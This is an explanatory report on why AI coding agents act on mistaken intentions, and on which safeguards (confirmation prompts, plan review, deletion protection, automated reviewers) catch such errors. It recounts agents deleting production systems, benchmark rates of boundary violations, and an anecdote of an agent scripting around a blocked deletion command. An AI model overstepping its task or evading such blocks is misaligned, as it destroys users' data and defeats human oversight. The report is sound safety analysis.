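# Safeguards against mistaken intentions in AI agents

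## Slips, mistakes and why a wrong intention is hard to notice

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools. It receives a task in ordinary language and proposes an action, such as running a shell command, changing a file or calling an online service. A surrounding program, called the harness, executes the action and returns the result. The model uses the result to propose the next action, and this repeats until the model stops. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex work this way. Programmers use them to write code and for operations work such as deleting old files, rolling back releases or changing the settings of running servers.

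In operations work, an agent can do serious harm while carrying out an ordinary request. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites the case of PocketOS, whose agent was reportedly working on a task in the staging environment, a copy of the system meant for testing. The agent deleted the live production database and its backups, which disrupted the car-rental businesses that relied on it. The instruction left a boundary unstated, and the agent misjudged what its action would affect.

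Engineers can choose from many safeguards, such as having a person approve each command. How much a safeguard helps depends on the kind of error, and psychologists classified errors long before AI agents existed.

### Slips, lapses and mistakes

The usual vocabulary comes from Donald Norman and James Reason, two psychologists who published on human error from the early 1980s. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, Reason classifies errors by the person's intention. If the person did not intend to act at all, the movement was involuntary and does not count as an error. If they intended to act but the action did not go as planned, the error is one of execution, either a slip (they did something other than what they meant) or a lapse (they forgot a step). If the action went as planned but missed its aim, the plan was inadequate, and Reason calls the error a mistake.

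His medical examples show the difference. A physician who writes a prescription for 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip. A nurse who delivers a dose late has had a lapse. A physician who uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic for a patient with kidney disease has made a rule-based mistake. A junior doctor who makes no adjustment because they don't know kidney disease requires one has made a knowledge-based mistake.

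Suppose a programmer asks an agent to tidy up a code repository that has accumulated old branches, which are parallel versions of the code. The agent decides to delete a branch named report-v1. If it types report-v2 in the command, that is a slip. If it meant to save a copy first and left that step out, that is a lapse. Now suppose it deletes report-v1 as intended, because it found no changes to the branch in eight months and concluded that nobody used it. If a billing program in another repository builds from report-v1 every night, the deletion is a mistake, even though the agent typed the command correctly.

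"Intention" here means what the agent has decided to do, to which object and for what purpose, along with the beliefs that make this seem right. The agent's written plan often shows it. Using the word doesn't imply that a model has or lacks experiences. The distinction between slips and mistakes requires only a plan and an action that someone can compare.

### Why the one who acts does not see it

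Alexander (1998), in *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain*, writes that to notice an error after acting, people need feedback about the action or its outcome, an expected result, and some process that compares the two.

In the branch example, the agent that slipped expected report-v1 to disappear, but the system reports that it has deleted report-v2. An agent that reads the output can see the difference. The mistaken agent also expected report-v1 to disappear, and the system reports that it has deleted report-v1. The comparison finds no discrepancy because the faulty intention is itself the standard. Checking more carefully against the same standard would give the same result.

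The agent might still notice its mistake from the wider consequences. In a 1990 study that Alexander summarises, Sellen asked 75 people to report the errors they made during the day and how they noticed them. They noticed 39.5% of the errors from the outcome and only 11.2% from the action itself. But people can notice an error from the outcome only if their plan includes some expectation about it, the outcome is observable, and they are watching closely enough to compare the two. The deleted branch meets none of these conditions well. The agent's only expectation came true within a second. The billing program will fail during the night, in a repository the agent has no reason to look at, quite possibly after its session has ended.

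In *Perspectives on Human Error*, Woods and Cook use the term local rationality to describe this situation. People use the knowledge they have to pursue the goals they have, so an erroneous act can seem perfectly sensible to them at the time. In the experiments that Woods and Cook review, people who knew how a story ended overestimated what anyone could have foreseen, even when the experimenters had warned them about the effect. "The agent should have checked" is also a judgment made in hindsight. It is usually true, but it does little to prevent the mistake, since the agent had no more reason to doubt this branch than the thirty others it deleted correctly.

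Laboratory results mostly fit this account. Allwood (1984), again in Alexander's summary, had sixteen people think aloud while they solved two statistics problems. They noticed 87% of their execution errors, which correspond to slips, and 52% of their errors in choosing a method, which Alexander treats as mistakes. The difference was mainly in the errors they spotted directly, which were 64% of execution errors and 23% of method errors. They found similar shares of each, 22% and 26%, because a result looked strange.

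An experiment by Rizzo and colleagues (1987), with sixteen people working on a database, had more mixed results. In one condition, participants missed between 14% and 18% of their errors, whatever the type. In the other, they missed 5% of slips and lapses and 32% of knowledge-based mistakes. So people do catch many of their own mistakes, but in a different way from slips. In both conditions, participants recognised most slips outright, while they more often noticed knowledge-based mistakes because a result looked odd. They can't notice a mistake that way if its result looks normal.

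### What a confirmation prompt checks

Many programs ask something like "Are you sure?" before they run a destructive command. This can work against a slip. If the prompt reads "Delete report-v2?", the user has a second chance to notice that they had a different branch in mind.

Some services use a stricter version and make the user type the name of whatever they are about to delete. The agent that slipped now types the name it was thinking of, report-v1. This does not match the target of the command, and the program refuses. The method works because the user has to produce the name again from the intention, and the same typing error is unlikely to occur twice. (An agent that simply copies the name out of the prompt throws this protection away.)

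The same prompts don't stop an agent that has mistakenly decided to delete report-v1. Asked whether it is sure, the agent confirms. It then types report-v1, the names match, and the branch is deleted, though nothing has checked whether someone uses it. The prompt checks only that the action matches the intention, and in a mistake it does. A second prompt, or one in red capitals, would repeat the same check.

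In one case from Alexander's aviation reports, air traffic control cleared an aircraft to descend to 8,000 feet. The captain understood this and meant to enter 8,000, but entered 3,000. A request to confirm 3,000 would have given him a fair chance of noticing. In another case, a captain about to land was waiting for the automatic voice to call out 30 and 20 feet before raising the nose. He did not realise that the callouts do not come when the aircraft descends too quickly, and he landed very hard. If asked whether he really wanted to wait for the callouts, he would surely have answered yes.

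A confirmation prompt is better at catching mistakes when it includes a relevant fact. "Delete report-v1? The billing program last read it nine hours ago" might well stop the agent, but it would do so because of the information looked up, and asking for confirmation would add little.

### Who catches mistakes in cockpits and control rooms

If people are badly placed to notice their own mistakes, others should catch many of them. Alexander looked for this pattern in the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a database of incidents that pilots and others report voluntarily. Pilots have a reason to report because the regulator, with some limits, waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days.

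She began with 1,091 reports from commercial passenger flights between 1988 and 1996 and kept the 245 that described an error by a flight crew member and explained how it was discovered. Two researchers coded each report independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They counted 49 slips, 101 lapses and 94 mistakes. Among the reports that showed who had noticed the error, the shares were as follows.

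| Who noticed | Slips | Lapses | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot who made the error | 14.0% | 25.9% | 18.9% |
| The other crew member | 25.6% | 16.5% | 22.2% |
| Air traffic control | 60.5% | 51.8% | 55.6% |
| Other ground staff | 0% | 5.8% | 3.3% |

Contrary to what the theory would suggest, controllers caught most errors of every type, and the differences between the types are not statistically significant. Alexander still concludes that pilots catch their own slips. She infers this from how few slips appear in the database, since pilots presumably correct them before there is anything to report. The inference is plausible and agrees with the laboratory work, but it rests on the absence of reports. Alexander also points out that the controllers' share is inflated, because pilots tend to file a report when a controller has seen the violation and they want the immunity.

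Reporting systems can miss nearly all errors. In a 1962 hospital study that Alexander reviews, an observer counted 93 medication errors by nine nurses, who had noticed none of them. Barker, who ran the study, estimated about 51,000 errors a year, compared with 36 reports. The nurses worked from medication cards, and once a card was written, nobody compared the treatment with the physician's original orders. Staff therefore followed any error on a card as if it were the physician's order. When patients did badly as a result, staff blamed the illness or a reaction to the drug.

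Alexander's explanation of why a controller can catch an error that a pilot cannot is more useful than the percentages. In the airspace she studied, controllers assigned altitudes to pilots by radio. A pilot who mishears the assignment and flies precisely to the wrong altitude cannot detect the error, because his instruments match what he believes he was told. The controller knows which altitude she assigned and can see where the aircraft is, and the other pilot may have heard the call correctly. They can catch the error without being more careful or intelligent than the pilot at the controls, because they have information he lacks.

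*Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) summarises an earlier synthesis, led by the psychologist David Woods, of several studies of simulated and real emergencies at nuclear power stations. When a crew had misjudged the state of the plant, the correction came primarily from crew members who brought a fresh point of view. Some crews may still have corrected themselves, and the summary gives no figures, so this is good evidence about where corrections come from but can't establish how often they come from a fresh point of view.

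The crews were suffering from what researchers call fixation. An operator's first diagnosis is usually reasonable on the evidence available at the time, but the operator keeps it after the evidence changes. De Keyser and Woods, whose 1990 work the book draws on, saw this take several forms. Some operators tried one explanation after another and never found the right one. Others kept repeating the same action or rechecking the same instrument, although it got them nowhere. Others explained away the warning signs and decided that all was well. These behaviours look nothing alike from outside, and an operator who tries many explanations can even look thorough.

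An operating-room incident in the same book shows how a false belief can lead people to look for a problem in the wrong place. During a heart bypass operation, a device that controlled the flow of a drug for lowering blood pressure sounded an alarm. The physicians found a closed valve on the line, opened it and restarted the device. It sounded the alarm again, with a message that seemed to mean that no drug was flowing. In fact the drug was pouring in, but the device worked by detecting drops, and a continuous stream has none. When the patient's blood pressure fell, the physicians switched the device off, which cut its power but left the line open.

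From then on they looked for the cause elsewhere, reasoning that a device that was off could not be delivering a drug. They looked at the bags of fluid only when they went to hang another drug on the same stand, and by then the bag was nearly empty. They had treated the low blood pressure correctly in the meantime, and the patient suffered no lasting harm. They found the problem without a newcomer's help, through an observation that did not depend on the misleading display.

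Woods and colleagues mention some ways a team can deliberately get a fresh view. It can bring in someone with a different background, appoint someone to criticise the group's diagnosis, or have some members form their opinions separately. Forming opinions separately matters because a newcomer who first listens to the crew's theory may come away sharing it.

### How often agents act on a wrong intention

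Ji and colleagues built a benchmark, UnderSpecBench, to measure what coding agents do when an instruction leaves something out. It has 69 families of operations tasks, such as deleting stale branches, rolling back a release or restarting a deployment. They modelled each family on a documented incident, a known vulnerability or the documented behaviour of a tool. Within a family the environment and the one correct action stay the same, and only the wording of the instruction changes, along three axes:

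- Intent clarity, in four levels, runs from a fully stated action to a vague request with hints that the system is live.
- Target certainty, also in four levels, runs from a unique name to phrases like "the old one" that fit several objects.
- Blast radius, meaning how much a wrong action can damage and for how many people, has two levels: a contained setting, or a shared or production one.

That makes 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions of each task and 2,208 instructions in total. The agents ran in isolated containers with confirmation switched off. After each run, a script identified what had changed in the environment and checked it against lists of what the agent should have changed and what it had to leave alone. A run counted as a boundary violation if the agent touched a wrong object or used a broader or more destructive operation than the task required.

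The abstract states that 55.8–67.8% of runs violated at least one boundary, but this range counts only the runs in which the agent acted. Over all runs, the range is 27.0–46.3%. DeepSeek-v4, for instance, acted in 83.0% of its runs and violated a boundary in 46.3% of all its runs, which is 55.8% of the runs in which it acted. The table shows both rates for each combination of harness and model, along with the share of runs in which the agent asked the user a question.

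| Harness and model | Acted | Overstepped, of all runs | Overstepped, of runs with action | Asked the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 27.9% | 58.5% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 32.2% | 56.0% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 46.3% | 55.8% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% | 44.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 32.6% | 67.8% | 31.8% |

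The benchmark is good at showing which omissions matter, but these figures do not measure how often agents go wrong in ordinary work. The wording in 31 of the 32 versions departs from the fully explicit instruction, no person checked the agent's commands before they ran, and the models were not the strongest of 2026.

The missing target matters most. When the instruction named a unique object, 67.9% of the agents' actions were correct and stayed within bounds, compared with only 8.6% at the vaguest level, where agents acted on a wrong object in 75.1% of cases. Agents held back somewhat more as the target became less clear, but even at the vaguest level the most cautious combination acted in 36.4% of runs and DeepSeek-v4 in 81.3%. Ji and colleagues found no tool-handling problems in the logs. The agents picked a plausible object from the context and carried out the command on it. In Reason's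 terms these are mistakes, and confirming the name of the object would have caught few of them.

Blast radius, the amount of damage a wrong guess could do, made almost no difference to how often agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the instruction described a contained setting and in 64.0% when it described a shared or production one. Outright refusals rose from 0.5% to 1.0%. With only two levels, this was a weaker manipulation than the other axes, but the rates were nearly the same at both levels for all five combinations.

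How far an error actually reached depended on the system the agent was working on. On tasks that change a single bounded thing, such as an issue or a build folder, agents exceeded the proper scope in roughly 14% to 38% of runs. On tasks that involve shared infrastructure, such as traffic routing or alerting, they did so in 59.8% of runs for one group of tasks and 77.2% for the other. Editing a routing table to fix one service can easily change how others behave.

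### Why "ask when unsure" is not enough

One remedy is to instruct the agent to ask whenever it is in doubt. Asking prevents some harm, since the agent stops to ask before deleting anything. The harness affects how often an agent asks. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs inside Codex and 10.5% inside OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by offering it as an explicit tool.

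But the last two columns of the table show that agents that ask more often don't necessarily overstep less when they act. Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 asked the user in 44.5% of runs and DeepSeek-v4 in 1.7%, yet both overstepped 55.8% of the time when they acted. If the questions had removed the risky cases, a smaller share of the remaining actions should have overstepped. The models differ in other ways, so this is not a controlled test. Still, even with the same model, Codex-5.1-mini, a larger share of actions overstepped in the harness where it asked three times as often.

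Agents asked more questions as the target became more ambiguous, but not steadily more as the intent became vaguer. For Claude Code with Haiku 4.5, a larger blast radius raised the rate only from 42.0% to 47.1%. Ji and colleagues attribute this to whether the agent can identify a missing fact to ask about. An agent that can see three failed workspaces can ask which one the user means, but a warning that the system is important gives it nothing specific to ask.

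The agent that believes nobody uses report-v1 is in a worse position than any of these. The instruction was clear and only one branch had that name. The only open question was whether anyone used the branch, and the agent's belief settled it before the agent could notice the question. An instruction to ask when unsure doesn't help, because the agent is sure. UnderSpecBench doesn't measure confidence, so it can't distinguish agents that overlooked an ambiguity from agents that noticed it and went ahead, though the result is the same for the data's owner.

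Alexander's study of pilots offers some evidence that doubt helps people notice their errors. The pilots noticed 12 of 24 knowledge-based errors themselves, but only 3 of 29 rule-based ones. The first result surprised her, because earlier research had found knowledge-based errors the hardest to notice. Her explanation is that a pilot who is improvising knows it and keeps looking for signs of trouble, while a pilot who is applying a familiar rule is convinced that it fits and stops looking. The samples are too small for the exact shares to be reliable. If her explanation is right, though, self-checking works worst where the agent feels surest, such as when it applies a rule that feels safe, like "No changes in eight months, so the branch is dead".

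Answering more questions also takes attention, and Anthropic reports that Claude Code users already approve 93% of permission prompts. A person who sees only "delete report-v1" and the agent's mistaken assurance that nobody uses it has no way to notice the mistake. The controller could correct the pilot because she knew the altitude she had assigned, and the physicians found the open line because they finally looked at the bag. Evaluating any safeguard, whether it is a person, a second model or a test run, therefore requires finding out what information it provides that the agent did not have.

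## A Terraform command that deleted a live course platform

On the evening of 26 February 2026, Claude Code deleted the database, servers and network of a live website while the owner watched. The site was the course platform of DataTalks.Club, a community that offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. It held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries.

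Alexey Grigorev founded the community and runs the platform alone. His *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* describes the evening step by step, including what he thought at each point. He added details in a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*. Both accounts are his, so readers can only infer the agent's assumptions from the messages he remembers.

### What Terraform does

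Terraform is a program for setting up servers, databases and networks rented from cloud services such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). The user writes configuration files that describe what should exist. Terraform works out what to create, change or delete, and sends the requests to the cloud service.

To do this, Terraform keeps a state file that records which real object each entry in the configuration refers to. *Purpose of Terraform State*, by the tool's maker, HashiCorp, gives the example of an entry called "foo" that stands for the server with the identifier i-abcd1234. Early prototypes had no state file and relied on tags attached to the cloud objects, but some kinds of object can't have tags. By default, Terraform stores the state in the folder where the user runs it. HashiCorp recommends remote storage for teams, so that everyone works from the same record.

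Three commands matter here:

- "terraform plan" is a dry run. As HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* explains, it updates the state from the real objects, compares the result with the configuration and lists the changes it would make.
- "terraform apply" makes the changes. It normally shows a new plan and waits for approval. An auto-approve option skips the question, even for deletions, and HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* advises anyone who automates this to review a plan first.
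- "terraform destroy" deletes everything that the configuration manages. HashiCorp's *terraform destroy command* presents it as a convenient way to clear up temporary environments, and notes that people don't usually want to destroy long-lived objects in production.

Terraform's plan command checks only the objects listed in its state file. If that file is empty, the command won't find a database that has been running in the account for years and will propose creating a new one. The plan is then consistent with the state file but wrong about what exists in the account.

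### How the evening went

Grigorev wanted to move a new project's website to AWS. He already managed the course platform with Terraform, and he decided to add the new site to the same setup so the two could share a private network. The agent advised him to keep the projects separate, but he overruled it to save perhaps $5–10 a month.

He was using a new laptop and assumed that his Terraform state was in remote storage, but it was a file on his old computer. The agent therefore ran the plan command with an empty state. He told Rootly that the plan proposed about a hundred new resources when he expected five or six. He had switched off Claude Code's permission checks, so the agent was already applying the plan while he was still puzzling over the number. He stopped it and asked why it was creating so many resources. The agent answered that Terraform had no record of any existing resources.

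By then the run had created some of the resources, which duplicated parts of the production system. Grigorev asked the agent to identify the duplicates with AWS's command-line tool and delete them. In the interview he says he told it to leave production alone, delete only the new resources and show him the list first. Meanwhile he copied an archive of the Terraform folder from the old computer and pointed the agent to it, so that it could compare the new resources with the old ones. He thought the cleanup had finished, but the agent was still working on it.

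The agent unpacked the archive, and the state file from the old computer replaced the current one without Grigorev noticing. The agent then reported that it could not finish the deletions the way it had been doing them and proposed running `terraform destroy`. It argued that removing the resources through Terraform would be "cleaner and simpler" because Terraform had created them. Grigorev writes that this "looked logical", and he let the command run.

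The argument for running destroy was sound until the agent unpacked the archive. The state file left by the interrupted run should have listed the duplicates, and destroy would have removed only those. The archived state file, which came from the old computer, listed the production system. It was also older than the duplicates, so destroy probably could not have removed any that were left.

Grigorev found out when the course platform stopped loading. In the AWS console, he saw that the database, private network, server cluster and load balancers were gone. He was calm at first because AWS made a backup every night at 2 AM. The event log still showed the latest backup, but he could not open it. By default, deleting a database also deletes its automated backups and leaves only manual snapshots, according to AWS's *DeleteDBInstance*. GitLab's *Turn off delete_automated_backups on RDS instances*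 notes that Terraform's database resource has the same default.

Around midnight, Grigorev upgraded his support plan to get a faster response. While he waited, he had to consider that the records of the older courses might be permanently lost. AWS staff found a snapshot that his console didn't show, and they had restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. A single table of course answers contained 1,943,200 rows. AWS's *Deleting a DB instance* says recovery "might be possible" for up to six days, which is too uncertain to rely on.

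### Why he stopped the first command and allowed the second

The first plan was a dry run based on false state. Its output would have looked right to someone who knew only the configuration and the state file, since Terraform should list a hundred new resources for a new system of that size. Grigorev caught the error because he knew that the platform already existed and roughly how much the new site should add to it. A colleague in their first week might well have approved the plan, and Grigorev himself might have too if the missing file had covered three resources instead of a hundred.

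His rough expectation was enough for him to stop the run, which had already created some duplicates that were a nuisance but did no harm to the platform. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, traces the loss to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake explains only the duplicates, because terraform destroy would have had nothing to delete with an empty state. The platform was in danger once the correct state file was back in place, because by then both Grigorev and the agent were wrong about which file Terraform was using.

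At this second step he knew nothing that contradicted the proposal, because he didn't know the state file had changed. He still had the skill, since he teaches Terraform and told Rootly that he knew this project well enough to change it if someone woke him at night. He says that if he had done the work by hand, he would not have unpacked the production state into the working folder and then run destroy, because he knows exactly what that does. But he had lost track of the state by delegating the file handling, so his expertise could not help him.

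The agent's proposal and his approval therefore both relied on the premise that Terraform's record described the duplicates. He read the proposal, found the reasoning valid and agreed. The command then did what it was supposed to do, which makes this a mistake rather than a slip. His oversight added nothing at this point because he had no separate source of information about what the command would delete.

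### Safeguards at the moment before the command

The rest of this comparison is analysis based on Grigorev's account and the tools' documentation. Suppose the agent has unpacked the archive and is about to run `terraform destroy`, with exactly one further safeguard in place.

A confirmation prompt from Claude Code would have shown the command and asked whether to run it, but Grigorev had in effect already approved it when he read the proposal and let it go ahead. Terraform's own prompt is more useful because it prints the plan before it asks. Grigorev's timeline describes the command that deleted the platform as an auto-approve command, so Terraform's prompt never appeared.

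A destruction plan would have had a better chance of revealing the mistake. The command "terraform plan -destroy" lists what destroy would delete, without deleting anything. The list would have been accurate because this plan, unlike the first one that evening, would have read a correct state file. The individual entries might not have revealed the mistake, since the duplicates came from the same configuration as the originals and had the same names. But the list would have been too long. It would have covered the whole platform, whereas the interrupted run had created only some of the resources and the agent had already deleted several of those. An implausible number had alerted Grigorev less than an hour earlier, so he would probably have noticed another one if he had read the list.

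Comparing identifiers would have been more reliable than having a reader judge the plan by its length. The agent had already listed the duplicates it meant to delete, so a short script could have checked every object in the destruction plan against that list and stopped at the first one missing from it. The timing of the plan also matters, because a plan made before the agent unpacked the archive would have shown only duplicates and would have been out of date by the time the command ran. HashiCorp warns of this general problem and tells users to check the final plan again before applying it.

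A second reviewer's chance of catching the error would have depended on what the reviewer saw. Given only the command and the agent's reason for it, another person or model would probably have agreed, as Grigorev did. The session history contained two grounds for objecting. First, Grigorev had asked to see a list before anything was deleted, and neither of his accounts mentions a list before the destroy command. A reviewer could have blocked the command for that reason alone, without understanding Terraform. Second, the agent had just unpacked a folder containing another state file, and a reviewer who opened that file would have found the production database. A second model with the full record could have caught the error, but it might also have missed it, since the agent had the same history and still proposed the command.

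Deletion protection, by contrast, works even if nobody notices anything wrong. AWS refuses to delete a database while this setting is on. It is on by default for databases created in the web console, but AWS's *deletionProtection* gives the setting's own default as "off", and Terraform users have to turn it on in their configuration. The setting would have saved the data, but it covers only the database, so destroy could still have removed other parts of the platform and taken the site offline. Grigorev rebuilt those parts fairly quickly.

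Terraform has its own protection, a setting called prevent_destroy. According to HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference*, Terraform rejects any plan that would destroy a resource with this setting. Protecting the database alone would have made the whole destroy command fail, and the site would have stayed up. The setting also blocks some legitimate changes, so HashiCorp recommends using it sparingly. It works only while it is in the configuration, so if someone removes the database's entry from the files, Terraform will delete the database. In *Prevent_destroy with apply*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum, nurhun asked how to protect resources from destruction by any means, and the reply was that only a policy in an external system could do so for certain.

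Neither protection distinguishes a duplicate database from the original. If the interrupted run had created a second database from the same configuration, the same settings would have blocked its deletion too. An agent sure that it was deleting a duplicate might then have treated the refusal as an obstacle and switched the protection off, which takes one command. Rootly reports Grigorev retelling a story from Twitter in which Codex, blocked from using a deletion command, wrote a Python script that did the same thing. The anecdote is second-hand, but it illustrates the risk. A refusal helps most when it goes to a person, who then has a reason to check which database would be deleted.

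A backup outside Terraform's control would have shortened the outage, because Grigorev could have started restoring the data that night without waiting for AWS to find a hidden copy. It would not have warned anyone or prevented the deletion. Restoring from it would still have lost some work, because a copy made at 2 AM would have been about 21 hours old when the agent ran the command, and students in the current course were submitting their final modules.

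If the new site had had its own AWS account and the agent had had a login for that account only, Terraform could not have deleted the production objects, even with the production state file in its folder. Grigorev says in the Rootly interview that separate accounts for development and production would make such an accident "technically impossible". That holds only if the agent can't find a production login elsewhere on the same laptop. Separate accounts would also have ruled out the simple network sharing he wanted, and they don't protect against an agent whose task is to change production, since that agent needs the access.

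### What he changed and what it costs

Grigorev began adding safeguards while he was still waiting for AWS. He gives a figure only for the cost of the support plan. The other entries in the last column follow from how each measure works.

| Change | What it does | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| The agent no longer runs Terraform commands | Grigorev reads every plan and runs the commands himself | His time on every change |
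| Terraform state in remote storage | Every computer uses the same record | Does not stop a deliberate destroy |
| Deletion protection in both AWS and Terraform | Blocks deletion of the database | He has to lift it for intended deletions, and an agent with enough access could lift it too |
| Backup files outside Terraform, with old versions kept | Survive the deletion of the database | Storage |
| Nightly restore test | Builds a database from the latest backup, runs a query on it and keeps it, stopped, as a spare | 20–30 minutes of running time to create it, then storage |
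| Separate Terraform project for the new site | One project can fail without the other | Both still share one AWS account |
| Paid support plan | One-hour response when production is down | About 10% on top of his cloud bill |

For this level of support, AWS currently charges the greater of $29 a month and 9% of the first $10,000 of monthly charges, with lower rates above that. The plan sped up recovery that night, but it does not prevent another wrong command.

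The first change in the table most directly addresses what went wrong. If Grigorev moves the files and runs the commands himself, he knows which state Terraform is using and can compare a plan with what he expects, but he loses some of the time the agent saved him. He decided against separate accounts because he didn't want the extra administration for one person, though he would use them if he had a team for each service. He also considered allowing production changes only through a reviewed pipeline, but thought this excessive when he would be approving his own requests.

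"This incident was my fault", Grigorev writes. He says he relied too much on the agent and on backups he had never fully tested restoring. He does not blame Claude, since he saw the destroy command and didn't stop it. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* (2026) likewise attributes the loss to improper supervision. That is a fair judgment of responsibility, but he could not have learned that the state file had changed by reading the same message more closely. Grigorev's remedy is to change the process that let the agent reach production. He told Rootly that he probably still has one problem, overconfidence in his Terraform skills.

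## People approving commands and people approving plans

Grigorev read the agent's argument for the destroy command, found it sensible and let the command run. An experiment Anthropic published six months later suggests that most people would have done the same, even with a command whose text made the danger plain.

### One dangerous command in a long session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command could not run because only the displayed text had changed.

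Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the command. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer, a second model that checks each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Adding the testers' decisions would have raised that total by only 6, to 943.

The testers were not working on their own projects, and people may read more carefully when their own database is at stake. Anthropic has some evidence from real use. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. But a model graded the harm, and the two groups of users may have been doing different kinds of work.

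Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it reported the results in an article announcing that the product would become the default. The article gives no false-block rate for the experiment, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Fatigue may not be the only cause of the decline over a session, since testers who click through quickly also get through more prompts.

The experiment's most important limitation for mistaken intentions is that the danger was visible in the text of the commands. A command that deletes the branch report-v1 looks the same whether the branch is abandoned or a billing program uses it every night. The experiment measured whether people were paying attention, but someone who pays full attention can still approve a mistake, so the miss rate for mistakes could well be higher than 86.4%.

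People did much better in a smaller experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The differences Yan reports suggest that participants who approved every action separately blocked roughly 60% of the overreaching ones. That was about 6 percentage points more than an automated reviewer blocked, but the groups were too small for this difference to show which was better.

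These participants saw only 18 prompts, each describing the action in ordinary words, and actions outside their assigned task stood out because they could compare each action with the task. People can sometimes notice such actions, but the conditions that helped these participants are rare in a coding session with hundreds of shell commands.

### What people do when the prompts keep coming

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported earlier. This rate alone is little evidence of careless review, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if one in a thousand were harmful.

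Users' settings are better evidence of approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading prompts after seeing too many. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. For 43% of users, the rule covered a whole programming language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything, because a Python script can delete files just as a shell command can. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks turned off.

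Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about such decisions. They warn that a user who keeps approving something may be worn out, and that tools should not treat repeated approval as a stable preference. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five commercial agents and found that the agents often make users choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer that they can't inspect or control much.

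Another group in Yan's experiment tried to decide in advance by writing one standing rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never". Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed those decisions until the action came up. The number of prompts fell from 18 to about 11, but total time was not reliably lower once Yan included the time spent writing the rules.

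The group with rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved every action. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through, people approved 133 at the prompt, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The groups differed in several ways, so the experiment can't explain why people with rules approved more. But the results show that an "ask" rule stops overreach only if the person then refuses the action.

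### What a command leaves out

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of incidents in which agents damaged or mishandled files. Missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions run without prompts. In 31, a prompt appeared but gave the user too little information (some reports fall into both groups). For example, a prompt for "python3 setup.py" looks like routine installation, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains, which the prompt doesn't show.

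Even a command that the user understands completely shows only the last part of the agent's intention. It names an object and an operation but leaves out why the agent chose that object, what it believes about it and what it means to do next. An action that is harmless alone can also be harmful after certain others. Unpacking an archive and destroying a set of duplicates are each harmless, but Grigorev lost his platform when the second followed the first. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) addresses this problem by testing an approval screen that links the agent's earlier actions to their combined consequence.

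A plan states more of the agent's intention than a command does. "Delete all branches without changes in eight months, since nobody uses them" contains the target, the purpose and the belief, and a colleague who knows about the billing program could object to the belief. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that people see the most informative displays (plans and previews of file changes) when they approve plans and file edits. Most approval prompts in use show a raw command on a single line.

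Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to run a single command. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more, which is probably right. Plans come up less often than commands, usually before the work has started, and they are written in sentences that the user can disagree with.

A rejected plan isn't necessarily wrong. The user may prefer another library, want a smaller change first, or have realised on reading the plan that they asked for the wrong thing. Users often reject a plan in order to revise it. Salerno and colleagues ask for tools that distinguish rejecting one action from rejecting a whole approach. The 39% doesn't separate dangerous plans from dull ones, or show how many accepted plans were wrong. Testing whether people can detect a bad plan requires showing them plans whose quality is already known.

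### Plans that read well and are wrong

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied this with 248 people recruited online. An agent built on GPT-3.5, now an old model, wrote step-by-step plans for six everyday tasks and then carried them out in a simulation. Three of the plans were sound and three were flawed. Some participants could edit the plan, while others could only read it. Some in each group could correct the agent during execution. All participants said whether they trusted the plan to give a correct outcome.

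He and colleagues count trust as calibrated when a person trusts a sound plan or distrusts a flawed one. Participants who could only read the plans distrusted the flawed ones in about 13% of cases, averaged over the three tasks, and the sound ones in about 13% too, so their trust barely depended on whether the plan was sound.

The flawed plans varied widely around the average, because some of them often worked anyway. The table gives each plan's score on a five-point scale, how often the task succeeded when nobody intervened, and how many of the people who could only read the plan distrusted it. The ranges cover both groups of these readers.

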